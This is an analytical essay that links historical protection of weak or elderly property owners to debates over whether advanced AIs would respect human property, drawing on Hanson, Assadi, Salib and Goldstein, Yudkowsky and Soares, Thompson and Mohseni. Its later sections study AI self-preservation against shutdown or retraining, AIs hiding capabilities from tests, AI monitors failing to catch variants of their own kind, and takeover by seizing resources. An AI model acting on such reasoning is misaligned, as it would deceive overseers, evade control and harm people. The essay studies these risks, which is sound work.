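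Droughts and floods cut average income by about a quarter, and villages had roughly twice as many witch killings in those years as in other years. Other murders did not increase. Witch killings did not increase during epidemics, although villagers blamed witches for illness far more often than for bad weather. Epidemics had no clear effect on income, so lost income seems to explain the killings better than a search for someone to blame. When Miguel allows for whatever affected the whole district in a given year, the estimated effect falls by a third, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in seven.

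A bad harvest raises c, because giving away food is harder on a hungry family, but it leaves the distant b unchanged. In the example with p = 0.6, the adult chooses to give support by a margin of only 0.8, so a rise in c of just over 8 per cent ends the support. But families in Meatu were probably not choosing who would starve, since maize often cost only about 11 US cents a kilogram. Most killings also took place in the year of the bad rains, before the worst of the resulting shortage.

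The district had about as many men as women over fifty, yet families killed very few old men. Miguel points out that old men gave their households a voice in village politics, whereas women had moved to their husbands' villages at marriage and grew old without siblings nearby. The condition for support suggests another reason. All-male village patrols took part in some of the killings, and p was zero for their members because they could expect to grow old but not to become old women.

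Appeals to gratitude had little effect. In 1987 President Ali Hassan Mwinyi told a rally in the district that some victims were the killers' own mothers and grandmothers, and asked, "Do (you) pay them back by killing them?" The courts also offered little protection. According to the government, police arrested 1,622 people over witch killings in the 1970s and 1980s, and courts convicted seven. An old woman in north-western Tanzania told WMC Women Under Siege that in 2015 men had beaten her, burned down her home and given her a day to leave her village.

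Miguel suggests giving old women pensions, which would make them a source of income for their families. He notes that witch killings in South Africa's Northern Province dropped sharply after old people there began receiving pensions in the early 1990s. Apartheid ended in the same years, so the pensions may not be the reason for the drop.

### A widow's contract

Old people with property could arrange something similar for themselves. On 7 January 1359, a widow named Alice made such an agreement with Thomas Reynald, a fur trader, in the English port of King's Lynn. The text is in *Private contract for maintenance in retirement* on ORB, an online reference book on the Middle Ages.

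Thomas and a partner had already granted Alice 104 shillings a year for life from a house they owned. She now agreed not to collect this rent as long as Thomas supported her. He promised her a room, a bed, candles, fuel and the help of a maid by day or night. Each Easter she would receive new clothes, including a fur-lined coat and three pairs of shoes. Her food was to be "of the same quality that Thomas provides for himself and his wife". She could also demand £2 13s. 4d., about half a year's rent, at any time.

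The mayor and the alderman kept the document granting the rent in the town's chest. If Thomas broke any of his promises, Alice would get the document back and could collect the 104 shillings again. When she died, it would go to him.

Suppose keeping Alice cost Thomas 80 shillings a year. He would gain 24 by honouring the agreement, because he would owe her 104 if he broke it. He would have a reason to break it only if her keep cost more than 104 shillings, perhaps after a bad harvest, and Alice would then get her rent back just when it bought less food. Otherwise the agreement would protect her whether or not Thomas liked her, needed her or expected to grow old himself. Her food would also improve as his standard of living rose, whereas the Anishinaabe still receive $4 a year.

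*Some Aspects of Social Security in Medieval England* (Clark, 1982) describes similar bargains in manor court records, where old peasants transferred land on condition that the new holder supported them. Even people without children could find a supporter this way. In Leuven, in present-day Belgium, a widow called her neighbours to testify that the man who had promised to care for her had failed to do so, and the court took the property away from him. An old man in the same town lost his case against his nephew, a butcher. He had said he couldn't bear the nephew's house because it smelled of meat and entrails.

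People knew that giving property away without conditions was dangerous. According to a verse on a club at a town gate in Jüterbog, in eastern Germany, anyone who gives his children his bread and goes hungry himself should be beaten to death with the club.

The custom of exchanging a farm for support in old age lasted for centuries. In *The institution of retirement on Scanian estates in the nineteenth century*, Lundh and Olsson (2002) found that farmers in southern Sweden gave up their farms at about sixty in return for board and lodging for life. Some made the agreement with their children and others with people outside the family. Tenants did this as well as owners, so even a rented farm could be worth enough to pay for an old couple's keep.

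Contracts may have mattered more when fewer people grew old. ORB estimates that only about 15 per cent of adults in medieval English towns lived to a modern retirement age. At p = 0.15, the support in the example is worth 2.7 to the person who gives up 10 to provide it. Middle-aged adults had better odds of reaching old age, but many probably still had little selfish reason to support the old. People who had nothing to hand over depended on family or charity, or kept working. Some received a corrody, a grant of food, clothes and shelter. Brown (2024), in *Social Security in Late Medieval England*, studied 260 corrodies in Durham and found that they supported men and women of all ages.

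Most families probably never put these arrangements in writing, and affection must have motivated much of the support. In 1983, more than a third of single old people in the United States lived with relatives, usually adult children. Property may still matter in such families. In 1985 the economists Douglas Bernheim, Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers found that American parents with more wealth to leave heard from their children more often, but only if they had at least two children, who could be rivals for an inheritance. Later work questioned how robust this result was.

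### Pensions and votes

A state pension works much like Samuelson's scheme, since today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Taxes are compulsory, and in many countries an office records who has contributed, so nobody needs to remember who supported whom. The odds of reaching old age have also improved. More than four in five young adults in rich countries can expect to reach 65. At p = 0.85, the support in the example is worth 15.3.

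The promise can be legally weak, however. Ephram Nestor paid into the American Social Security system for nineteen years before the government deported him in 1956 for belonging to the Communist Party in the 1930s. Congress had passed a law stopping the pensions of people deported on such grounds. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four, ruling that workers have no property right in their future pensions.

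Pensioners' votes seem to protect them. In 2010 Britain's government promised to raise the state pension every year by the highest of price inflation, wage growth and 2.5 per cent. In 2024 a new government took the winter fuel payment, worth £200 to £300 a year, away from about ten million pensioners. After heavy losses in the local elections of May 2025, it restored the payment for pensioners with incomes of up to £35,000. But votes can't be the whole explanation, because Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found in 2004 that dictatorships spent about as much on pensions as democracies with similar incomes and populations.

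British pensioners abroad are a more direct comparison. If they live in the United States, their pensions rise every year under an agreement between the two countries. If they live in Canada or Australia, their pensions stay at the amount paid when they moved or first claimed. Someone who moved to Canada in 2000 on the full basic pension still received £67.50 a week in 2025, when the same pension paid £176.45 in Britain. More than 400,000 people have frozen pensions, although they paid the same contributions as other pensioners. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their case in 2010, and until 2024 they lost their British vote after fifteen years abroad.

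Governments that need to save money usually cut the pensions of people who haven't retired yet. France's 2023 reform raised the minimum pension age from 62 to 64 in steps and left existing pensioners alone. Even so, protests continued for months, and in late 2025 parliament suspended the change until after the 2027 presidential election.

Current pensioners have lost money where voters had less control over the decision. Greece cut existing pensions repeatedly after 2010 under agreements with its foreign lenders. In Detroit's bankruptcy of 2013 and 2014, a federal judge ruled that the city could cut pensions despite a guarantee in Michigan's constitution. Most retired city workers lost 4.5 per cent of their pensions and all future inflation increases. Some of Detroit's lenders recovered less than a fifth of what the city owed them. Charitable foundations and the state contributed hundreds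 of millions of dollars to limit the pension cuts and save the city's art collection.

Rich countries now have about 33 people over 65 for every 100 of working age, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects about 52 by 2050. Keeping each pension at the same share of wages would then cost each worker nearly 60 per cent more. In 2025 the trustees of the American system projected that its retirement fund would run out in 2033, after which it could legally pay only 77 per cent of promised pensions. The fund last came close to running out in 1983. That year Congress delayed one inflation increase by six months and began taxing the pensions of better-off retirees. It also raised the pension age from 65 to 67, but this affected nobody then older than 45.

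## The argument that AI would respect human property, and the history it cites

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compared choosing future robots far abler than people to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so he should care much more about whether the locals obey laws that protect property than about their other values. Hanson thought that if robots used the same law among themselves as with people, human savings could buy a comfortable place in their world. He drew on the fact that younger people could agree to take the savings of everyone over eighty, but in rich countries nobody seriously proposes it.

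The next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explained why robots might keep to that law. Everyone else could rob almost any small group if they agreed to do it. But agreement is hard to reach, and a majority that has done it once can do it again more easily, so its members have reason to fear being robbed next. His argument requires that the robots be part of human society and gain power gradually and lawfully.

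### Why AIs might fear being next

In an essay he last revised in January 2026, Assadi proposes giving property rights to AIs that have lasting goals of their own. These AIs could earn wages, make contracts, and own land or shares. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI laboratories, so he has a commercial interest in AI progress.

His main illustration is Alaska, where property other than federal land is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks the main thing stopping them is that other Americans would then fear for their own property, and would work and invest less.

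Rough arithmetic supports him. Divided among all other Americans, the trillion dollars would come to a one-time payment of about $3,000 each. Invested at 5 per cent, it would bring in $50 billion a year. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so the other states would be worse off if the scare reduced output by even 0.2 per cent, or about $60 billion a year.

Alaskans work, however, and people living among advanced AIs might not. Assadi answers that AIs would become obsolete too. In a February 2026 interview with Filan, he imagined three types of AI, the weakest only slightly more capable than people. If the stronger types took human property because people had become useless, the weakest type would expect to lose its own savings once newer models had replaced it and nobody needed its work.

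Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, makes a similar argument. Taking the wealth of everyone over 90 would require a collective decision, he argues, and most people would object because they hope to reach 90 themselves. He would leave theft by a single AI to the police and courts. He also thinks that a peaceful loss of human power to AIs could be morally acceptable, as long as the AIs don't kill or impoverish people.

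### Trade instead of fear

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a Virginia Law Review article by Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, proposes similar rights for a different reason. Salib and Goldstein argue that because a company can shut down or retrain any AI it owns, an AI whose goals differ from the company's has a reason to resist, so each side does best by disabling the other first. A peace treaty wouldn't help, they argue, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the destroyed side couldn't sue.

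Small contracts avoid this problem. People might give an AI computing power in return for a cancer treatment, and a court could enforce the bargain. If such exchanges continued, the value of future trade could exceed what either side would gain by fighting. Such repeated dealing protects people only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many think, because even an AI that is better at every task gains by leaving the less valuable tasks to humans.

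Suppose an hour of an AI's time is worth $1,000 in research, and it can clean a laboratory in a minute, while a person would need an hour. Cleaning costs the AI about $17 in lost research, so it would gain by paying a person anything less to do it. But if it can run another copy of itself for 50 cents an hour, cleaning costs less than a cent. People keep a comparative advantage in both cases, but they could live on the wage only in the first. Even $17 an hour might be too little to protect people if they also owned most of the world's land and companies.

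Assadi's argument depends on reputation with third parties, specifically on what AIs would conclude about one another from how they treated people. It doesn't depend on wages, because he assumes that people may have no useful work to do.

### Filan's objections

Filan doubted that Alaska was a good comparison. He argued that property rights are useful because they encourage people to work and invest, so an economy loses little by withdrawing them from people who do neither. He added that Alaskans could put up some resistance, and that other Americans can easily imagine being in their place. Assadi replied that weak groups have often made conquest expensive, but he didn't want to rest his argument on human resistance.

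Filan then suggested that AIs could respect the property only of those who were still useful. An AI that still worked would be safe under this rule, so it would have no reason to defend people. Assadi said that this would be a bad rule for anyone who planned to stop working. Filan found it plausible that AIs would keep becoming obsolete, but pointed out that designers might make AIs easy to upgrade, so some might never need to fear replacement.

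Assadi and Filan discussed an economy in which strong AIs do 60 per cent of the work and weaker AIs do the rest. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might strike if the strong ones robbed humans. Filan answered that the strong AIs could take over the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves, which no conqueror of Alaska could do. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first, and that the economy would still need small, cheap systems for simple jobs. The threat of a strike seems the weakest part of Assadi's case, because the weaker AIs would strike only if they already saw the robbery of humans as a danger to themselves.

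Filan's best evidence was his impression that most researchers who worry about AI still eat meat. By Assadi's reasoning, people who expect powerful AIs should stop killing pigs to set a good example, and these researchers, unlike most people, have considered this. Assadi replied that pigs don't observe any rule against killing, so there is no shared rule to protect. But he also said that he might think again about becoming a vegetarian.

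Seizures could also spread by accident. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of deciding to take human property, and that once one had done it, others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 such AIs deciding independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63 per cent. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but hoped that the other AIs would stop the thief, as the United States should have stopped settlers from invading Cherokee land.

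When asked about partial seizure, Assadi conceded that taking part of a weaker group's property can be economically rational, and said that people who fought a war with AIs might end up with less than they were owed, as the Cherokee did. The nawab of Bengal, who kept 30 per cent of his stipend, would fit that outcome. Assadi's argument is therefore mainly about total seizure. He put the risk of extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

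Filan also asked why anyone would pay to build an AI that keeps its own wages. Assadi answered that companies would train their AIs to willingly hand over part of their earnings, which would reward companies for getting the training right. But a company that can do that can presumably also train them to leave human property alone. Assadi said that the first AIs would probably be easy to train this way, but later generations might drift, and property rights would protect people then.

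### Property rights for AIs alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AIs could protect one another's property without protecting ours. They argue this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If you see a farmer take eggs from a hen, you don't conclude that he would steal from you. Two AIs could likewise agree to respect each other's belongings without pretending that slow, much less intelligent creatures like us own most of the Earth.

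They also expect AIs to have better evidence of one another's trustworthiness than past conduct. An AI might be able to inspect another's mind to check that it is honest, or two AIs might jointly build a third that both trust. People couldn't join such arrangements because they couldn't tell an honest design from a fraudulent one.

Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. He also points out that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though the man will never understand its legal and software systems. But Amazon and the ice cream seller are both subject to a government stronger than either of them.

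Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans who own property alongside advanced AI to mice in a city whose laws give them most of the property and control of all major decisions. They can't say when or how the people in the city would take over, but they are confident that the mice wouldn't stay in charge. The boy nawabs of Bengal were in a similar position, since they held the title while the East India Company made the decisions. But the analogy is about losing power, which doesn't always mean losing income. The nawabs' family kept a large income for more than a century after it lost power.

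Both sides agree that property rights wouldn't restrain a single AI that surpassed everyone else at once. They disagree about how likely that is. Assadi puts the chance of a rapid burst of AI progress driven by software alone at 5 to 10 per cent, while Yudkowsky and Soares call it a hard question and think a plan that depends on many rival AIs is weak from the start.

### Owners who are left behind

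People might also lose their position even if their property is never seized. The AI researcher Beren Millidge compares human owners of capital to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but newcomers made most of the new fortunes, in factories and railways. Human investors might likewise miss the best new businesses, which may need little outside money. They would also have little control over companies whose AI managers understood the business far better than they did.

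Suppose the economy doubles several times, and each time people receive half of the growth on what they own while AIs get the rest. After ten doublings, people would be about 58 times as rich but would own less than 6 per cent of the economy. If AIs took only 1 per cent of the growth, people would still own 95 per cent. Millidge's conclusion depends on how much of the growth goes to AIs, and he thinks existing owners usually capture less than half of new value.

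British peers did worse than the people in this example, but their wealth began to fall more than a century after industrialisation started, when they had already lost control of Parliament. Missed investments therefore probably explain only part of their decline. Millidge expects human political power to last longer than human economic power, which would leave people in a better position than the peers were.

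A small share of the economy may also be safer than a large one, since there is less to gain by taking it. If so, people would be in most danger while they still owned much of the economy but no longer contributed to it.

Millidge wants to prevent independent AI populations that can trade and support themselves, whereas Assadi thinks AIs will end up with most property whatever people do and would rather they acquire it under human law.

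### Checking Assadi's history

Assadi is right that some Indian royal houses kept their lands until after the British left. But Hyderabad, the example he gave Filan, had already lost territory to the British. The princes kept their states while they were useful as allies. Once neither Britain nor independent India needed them, they lost their states and then their pensions.

Usefulness also explains two other cases that Assadi gave Filan. The Spanish made nobles of the Aztec royal family because it was easier to rule Mexico through people others already obeyed. The Mongols gave up a plan to turn northern China into pasture after an adviser, Yelü Chucai, pointed out that they could tax the Chinese instead.

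Assadi contrasts Thomas Jefferson, who wanted Indigenous nations to take up modern farming and part with land they no longer needed, with Andrew Jackson, who removed them by force. The two did differ, but less than he suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would obtain the Indian land within the state's borders. The following year Jefferson privately told the governor of Indiana Territory that he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay them. Treaty terms were already getting harsher in the 1820s, before Jackson became president in 1829. The Cherokee did much of what Jefferson had asked but still lost their land.

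Assadi also argues that removal was irrational because other nations stopped trusting the United States, but later treaties show little sign of this cost.

His figures for the collapse under War Communism roughly match those of historians, who still debate how much of it the civil war caused. More importantly, the Bolsheviks probably did most of their damage by seizing the harvests of working peasants. People living on dividends from an AI economy would be much more like landlords than peasants, and Japan and Taiwan dispossessed their landlords without deterring other investors.

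### Tasmania

Assadi names the British colonisation of Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, as the most plausible case in which total seizure was clearly rational. In his account, rising seas had cut the Aboriginal population off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and they had gradually lost most of their technology. They had no authorities the colonists could negotiate with. The colonists killed most of them in a brief war and sent the rest to a penal colony, where they died out.

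Historians dispute several parts of this. The Black War lasted from 1823 to 1831 and killed more than 200 colonists and probably at least 600 Aboriginal people. Nicholas Clements, writing for the University of Tasmania, says that Tongerlongeter, leader of the Oyster Bay nation in the south-east, spread such fear that convicts refused to work alone or unarmed. In 1830 Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur ordered thousands of settlers to form a human chain across the settled districts. The National Museum of Australia's *The Black Line* describes this as an attempt to intimidate, capture and displace the Aboriginal people living there. The settlers caught only two people.

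Arthur had more success with George Augustus Robinson, who travelled the island with Aboriginal companions to persuade the remaining groups to stop fighting. On 7 January 1832 Tongerlongeter came to Hobart to meet Arthur, after what Clements, in *Historic Battles and Exile in Tasmania*, calls an armistice. Green Left's *Tongerlongeter* (2023), a review of the book Clements wrote with the historian Henry Reynolds, says he came to negotiate the armistice and his people's exile to Flinders Island, off the north-east coast. So the Aboriginal Tasmanians did have leaders, and the governor dealt with them. Arthur later told London that failing to make a treaty at the start had been a serious mistake.

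It is harder to say how freely they agreed. TheCollector's *4 Aboriginal Leaders of the Tasmanian Black War* reports that the last group in the settled districts, 26 people, had been surrounded only a week before the meeting in Hobart. Robinson had also told Mannalargenna, a leader in the north-east, that those who stopped fighting could stay in their own districts. Reconciliation Tasmania's timeline entry *1835* records that Mannalargenna died in exile on Flinders Island that December. Reynolds argues that the exiles went because Robinson persuaded them, which makes their departure part of an agreement. A reviewer in Australian Book Review called this view "irresistible", but nobody has found a written treaty.

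The exiles believed they had made a bargain. In their *Petition to Her Majesty Queen Victoria, 17 February 1846*, they wrote that they "freely gave up our Country" after defending themselves. Of their agreement with Robinson and Arthur, they said "we have made our part of it good". They also wrote the petition to stop the return of Henry Jeanneret, a superintendent whose rule they hated. He did return, but lost the post again in 1847.

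By then few of the exiles were left. The National Museum of Australia's *Residence of the Aborigines, Flinders Island, by John Skinner Prout, 1846* says that the authorities had exiled 134 people and that 47 remained in 1847. So That We Remember's *April Six*, drawing on a history by John Harris, puts these figures at 242 and 44. Assadi writes that nobody fully understands why they died, but the museum cites poor living conditions, disease and neglect. The government moved the survivors to Oyster Cove, near Hobart, and did not return their country to them.

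Assadi told Filan that the Tasmanians are "basically extinct", apart from one small community descended from Aboriginal women and seal hunters. He doubts many other claims of Aboriginal descent. The Aboriginal Land Council of Tasmania, however, calls the people exiled to Flinders Island "our ancestors". In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, though some of them come from mainland families. The state's parliament returned twelve pieces of land in 1995, including Oyster Cove, and the site of the Flinders Island settlement was returned in 1999.

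These corrections make the Tasmanian case worse for Assadi's argument than he allows. He explains the outcome partly by saying there was no one to negotiate with. If Reynolds is right, there was an agreement, and it failed because the exiles had already given up the land, the colonists needed nothing more from them, and no court or outside protector would enforce it. The colonists who had taken that land also kept respecting one another's titles to it and investing in sheep.

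### Would other AIs expect to be next?

Settlers in Tasmania had little reason to fear losing their own farms the way Aboriginal people lost their land, because the line between the two groups was obvious to everyone. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson on LessWrong, identifies such a clear boundary as the main danger, because it can make taking the victims' property look like a special case. The post therefore recommends having many kinds of robots and robot-human mixtures, all under one legal system. It also warns that the safety of the elderly is weak evidence for the power of law, because people feel compassion for them. The treatment of hated minorities, whom most people wouldn't mind robbing, is a better test.

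Assadi also wants to blur the boundary between humans and AIs. He expects them to work in the same organisations, and thinks that denying rights to AIs would make "AIs against humans" the natural division. If people and AIs owned shares in the same companies, seizing the humans' shares might worry other shareholders. But share registers record who owns each share, which would make it easy to take only the humans' shares.

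The poem Assadi quotes in support, Martin Niemöller's "First they came", is about people who didn't see the danger in time. Medieval lenders made the same mistake. The Riccardi stayed on as Edward I's bankers after he expelled England's Jews in 1290. They apparently saw the Jews as a separate case, but four years later Edward seized the Riccardi's assets too.

Assadi hopes AIs would be harder to fool, because each would know from the start that newer models were coming. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs wouldn't need to guess one another's intentions. AIs that had to judge one another by past behaviour would learn something about an AI from its theft of human property, but AIs that could read one another's intentions directly would have little use for that evidence, even if they all expected to become obsolete.

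## How humans facing advanced AI would differ from every human case

The colonists of Tasmania had little use for Aboriginal people's work, but most conquerors wanted the people they conquered to go on farming, paying tax or serving as soldiers. Advanced AI might need none of this from humans. Most of the ways it would differ from human conquerors would weaken a protection that weaker parties have relied on, but a few might give people advantages that no weaker party has had.

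### If human work loses its value

The East India Company cut the nawab of Bengal's stipend, but it always needed Bengal's peasants, whose taxes paid for its army. This need gave the Company a reason to want them alive, though it protected them poorly, since the Company kept collecting revenue during the famine of 1770. If human work were worth nothing to AIs, v in the breach condition would be zero, and only reputation and the cost of seizing human property would give AIs a selfish reason to leave it alone.

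*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares two possibilities. If AI can do some essential tasks but not others, people move into the others, where their work is scarce and well paid. If AI can replace human thinking in general and keeps improving, its share of cognitive work approaches 100 per cent. People might still run their own economy beside the AIs' much larger one if AIs respected human ownership of physical capital, but this possibility gives no reason to expect that they would.

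People might not see their loss of bargaining power coming. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), income from work near full automation is the product of the shrinking margin of tasks that only people can do and the productivity of the economy around them. If the margin halves while productivity doubles, workers earn as much as before. High wages would therefore be weak evidence that AIs will continue to need people.

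Salib and Goldstein think much depends on what AIs are short of. An AI that can run copies of itself isn't short of time, but it may be short of chips or energy. An AI short of chips could gain by hiring people and paying them in something else, since people don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to take over the world's power supply and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would end an energy shortage by developing fusion power. But Noah Smith, the economics writer whose argument they build on, allows that an AI could still gain by starving people if it can turn energy into more computing power, a point Mohseni also stresses.

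### Institutions that needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and economies have served people partly because they needed people's labour, taxes and military service. Even abusive systems had limits, because they couldn't run without people. AIs could fill these roles for the price of computing power, so institutions might slowly stop serving people without anyone seizing power or breaking a promise.

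The Indian soldiers' mutiny of 1857 shows how much a ruler's need for helpers can matter, but an army of AI copies would have no soldiers from the weaker side who could mutiny. Copying might also remove the protection that weak parties get when strong ones compete, because copies of one model may bargain as a single party, as Mohseni notes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) considers forecasts of this kind rather unlikely. It objects that they assume AI would keep progressing without interruption while people lost influence, and that they neglect the social questions that set them apart from more technical accounts. People who noticed this loss might well slow the technology down. That is a good reason to doubt the forecast, but people would still have less influence over institutions that no longer needed them.

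### A gap that may never close

Weaker human parties have sometimes recovered. The Māori population grew again, and Māori voters and lawyers then won some redress. AIs might be much further ahead of people than any empire was of its subjects, and might stay ahead. A stronger party that expects no such recovery has little reason to fear later claims, so redress would depend on its goodwill.

People might not know how large the gap in ability was. Suppose they would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable. In Mohseni's model, such an AI hides its ability if the loss from hiding is less than the value of continuing to operate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 100 and tests would expose the AI 40 per cent of the time, it will accept any loss below 60 to hide. This applies to an AI with good intentions too, so concealment wouldn't prove that it was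 hostile.

The shift in power could also take only a few years. Some human shifts were nearly that fast. The East India Company went from kingmaker to tax collector in Bengal in eight years, though Māori had more than a century to organise before redress began. A fast shift gives the weakening side less time to adapt and, because of the commitment problem, more reason to act early, perhaps by halting progress that could have benefited both sides.

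An AI that never aged or became obsolete would have no selfish reason to support the weak in the hope of similar support later. Thompson, however, sees a long life as a protection, because an AI with backups can be patient. AIs and people also couldn't marry or have children together. Many New Zealanders have both Māori and European ancestors, which makes it harder to treat the two groups as separate peoples with opposed interests. Shared companies might join people and AIs in a similar way, but investors can sell their shares.

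### Advantages that no weaker party had

Humans design the first AIs and start as the stronger side, whereas the Indian princes couldn't choose what the East India Company would want. Humans can try to build AIs that care about them, and to bind AIs to future terms while humans can still switch them off. Mohseni thinks such commitments should come early, because later ones would reflect the AIs' greater bargaining power. The commitments would also have to keep binding AIs that might one day outwit whoever enforces the terms.

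Developers also choose which AIs to copy, much as farmers choose which animals to breed. Mohseni calculates when this is enough to keep AIs sharing resources with people. Suppose AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, and well-designed ones leave a fifth of theirs to people. A variant that leaves nothing will spread unless penalties take at least a fifth of its resources on average. If monitors catch it half the time and take 60 per cent of its resources, it loses an average of 30 per cent, so it dies out. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, they catch fewer offenders as these variants become common. Once the variants make up more than a third of the population, they take over.

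AIs also learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about keeping promises. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs might pick up a preference for people doing certain jobs, which would keep some human work valuable however inefficient it was. But human writing also includes the Government of India's reasons for ignoring the nawab's treaties, and nobody can be sure which parts an AI would act on.

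An AI might also learn to care about something that only resembles human welfare. In Mohseni's model, an AI that gives 90 per cent of its concern to a measure that only half reflects human welfare bargains like one that gives 82 per cent to human welfare itself. This loss is small, but it would be proportionally larger for an AI that cared less to begin with.

### Four protections against an AI that doesn't care

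In a paper revised in June 2026, Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks what would restrain a very strong AI that cares nothing for people and wants something they own, such as zinc. He removes people's protections one at a time. The last column of the table, which is not his, covers what would remain if people's output were worth nothing to the AI.

| Protection | How it works | If human output is worthless |
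|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | A government takes the zinc back and punishes the AI | Can still work, if people are strong enough to punish it |
| Exit to rival AIs | The local AI takes less, so that people don't move away | Fails, because no AI gains by keeping or attracting people |
| A patient monopolist | The AI taxes people lightly enough that they keep producing | Fails, because there is nothing to tax |
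| Selling on credit | People produce little until the AI pays in advance | Fails, because the AI wants nothing they could produce |

Exit and patience depend on the same condition. Robbing people brings the AI S in the first year and s in each later year, when people have fled or produce less. Taking a moderate amount brings T every year. The AI holds back if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI holds back when δ is at least 0.78. But suppose people's work adds nothing and the AI wants their land, which it can use at least as well as they can. After seizing the land, it would earn at least as much each year as it could have taken from them each year, so s would be at least 30. Even an extremely patient AI would then seize the land, because no δ below 1 is high enough to stop it.

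Thompson warns that making AIs short-sighted so that they seek less power may instead encourage them to rob people. This warning assumes that people will still have something to sell later, which gives a patient AI a reason not to rob them. If they will have nothing to sell, a patient AI is no safer, and a short-sighted one might at least not plan a seizure years ahead.

Selling on credit worked for the African villagers in Leeson's study because the caravans needed them to gather the rubber. An AI that could gather it more cheaply by itself would need the forest but not the villagers' labor.

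Sanctions can work whatever people produce, as long as people don't lose too much by punishing the AI. Suppose people lose 50 from a theft and would lose 20 by punishing the AI. They will punish it, and it will trade honestly because it expects this. If AIs also run the banks and hospitals, people might lose 80 by switching them off, and the AI would no longer believe the threat. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this danger, where an organisation keeps the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but has no workable alternative to it. It recommends independent backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsals of the changeover.

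Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if sanctions, exit and patience all fail at once. That seems unlikely if the three are independent. But exit and patience both depend on human output having value, so if it has none, both fail and only sanctions remain. Thompson expects human output to keep some value because of comparative advantage, and his optimism is probably justified only as long as it does.

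He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to rob them, though it might harm them with pollution, and they could pay it to stop. But they would have to pay with something it wanted and couldn't take.

### How much an AI would have to need people

Mohseni, writing in November 2026, asks how much an AI would have to depend on people for it to benefit from keeping them as well off as they were before AI. He measures the AI's independence by θ, the fraction of its full output that it could still produce without people, so an AI at θ = 1 doesn't need them at all.

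People may need a smaller share of the world's resources than they have now, because AI helps them do more with each unit. In the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, if they get five times as much out of each unit, a fifth of the resources makes them as well off as before. This share, x_h, is then 0.2. He also allows for a minimum share that keeps human workers and institutions going. If that minimum is no larger than 0.2, a deal can benefit both sides only if

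θ < 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Suppose the AI, with all the resources, would produce 100 with people's help, and people need a fifth of that. If θ, the fraction it could produce without them, is 0.7, it would produce 70 alone. Giving people a fifth leaves it 80, so the deal is worth making. If θ is 0.9, it would produce 90 alone and would give up no more than 10, half of what people need. Making the AI a thousand times more productive doesn't change this, because its output with and without people grows in the same proportion.

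The condition makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee it. If a 5 per cent share is enough to keep people working, an AI that bargains hard enough can offer only that, unless people would do better by refusing. Competition between AIs would raise the offer, but never above 1 − θ. Comparative advantage gives people something to sell, but to stay as well off as before, they must add more to the AI's output than the fifth they need.

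People can also gain from being able to do damage. If θ is 1 but the AI would lose a quarter of its output in a conflict, it will still concede a fifth to avoid it. If its output then grows tenfold and the damage people can do stays the same, the loss falls to 2.5 per cent, and so does the most it will concede. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would automatically destroy resources AIs value if they took over. This could make a takeover more damaging to AIs, but people would face the risk of an accident.

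Once people have neither kind of leverage, their position depends on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni represents this as a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means the AI values only its own goal. When x_h is 0.2, the weight must be above 0.76 for an AI that produces 10 from all the world's resources, and above 0.97 for one that produces 100. He warns that these figures depend on the units, but the required weight approaches 1 if the AI always has a use for more resources.

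### Objections and replies

One objection is that very unequal partnerships survive in nature. Mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Mohseni replies that the weaker partner lasts only while the stronger one needs it or controls how it reproduces. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do a job they had done. In the United States, most horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. But horses owned nothing, so their fate is weak evidence about what happens to obsolete owners.

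Others argue that growth will let an AI support people with a small share of its resources. Mohseni agrees, but argues that an AI that doesn't care about people still has no reason to give up even a small share. Growth does lower the amount of care needed. In the example, if people also become ten times better at using resources, they need only 2 per cent of the total, and the required weight stays at 0.76. He doubts that this can continue for ever, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

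A third objection is that an AI with no need for people could leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that people would then be no worse off than before, but he thinks an AI with open-ended goals would want their resources and could harm them without a war by outbidding them for land and energy. But the AI would have to pay whoever owns the land. As long as property rights held, the owners might become rich, and the losers would be those who had to buy or rent from them.

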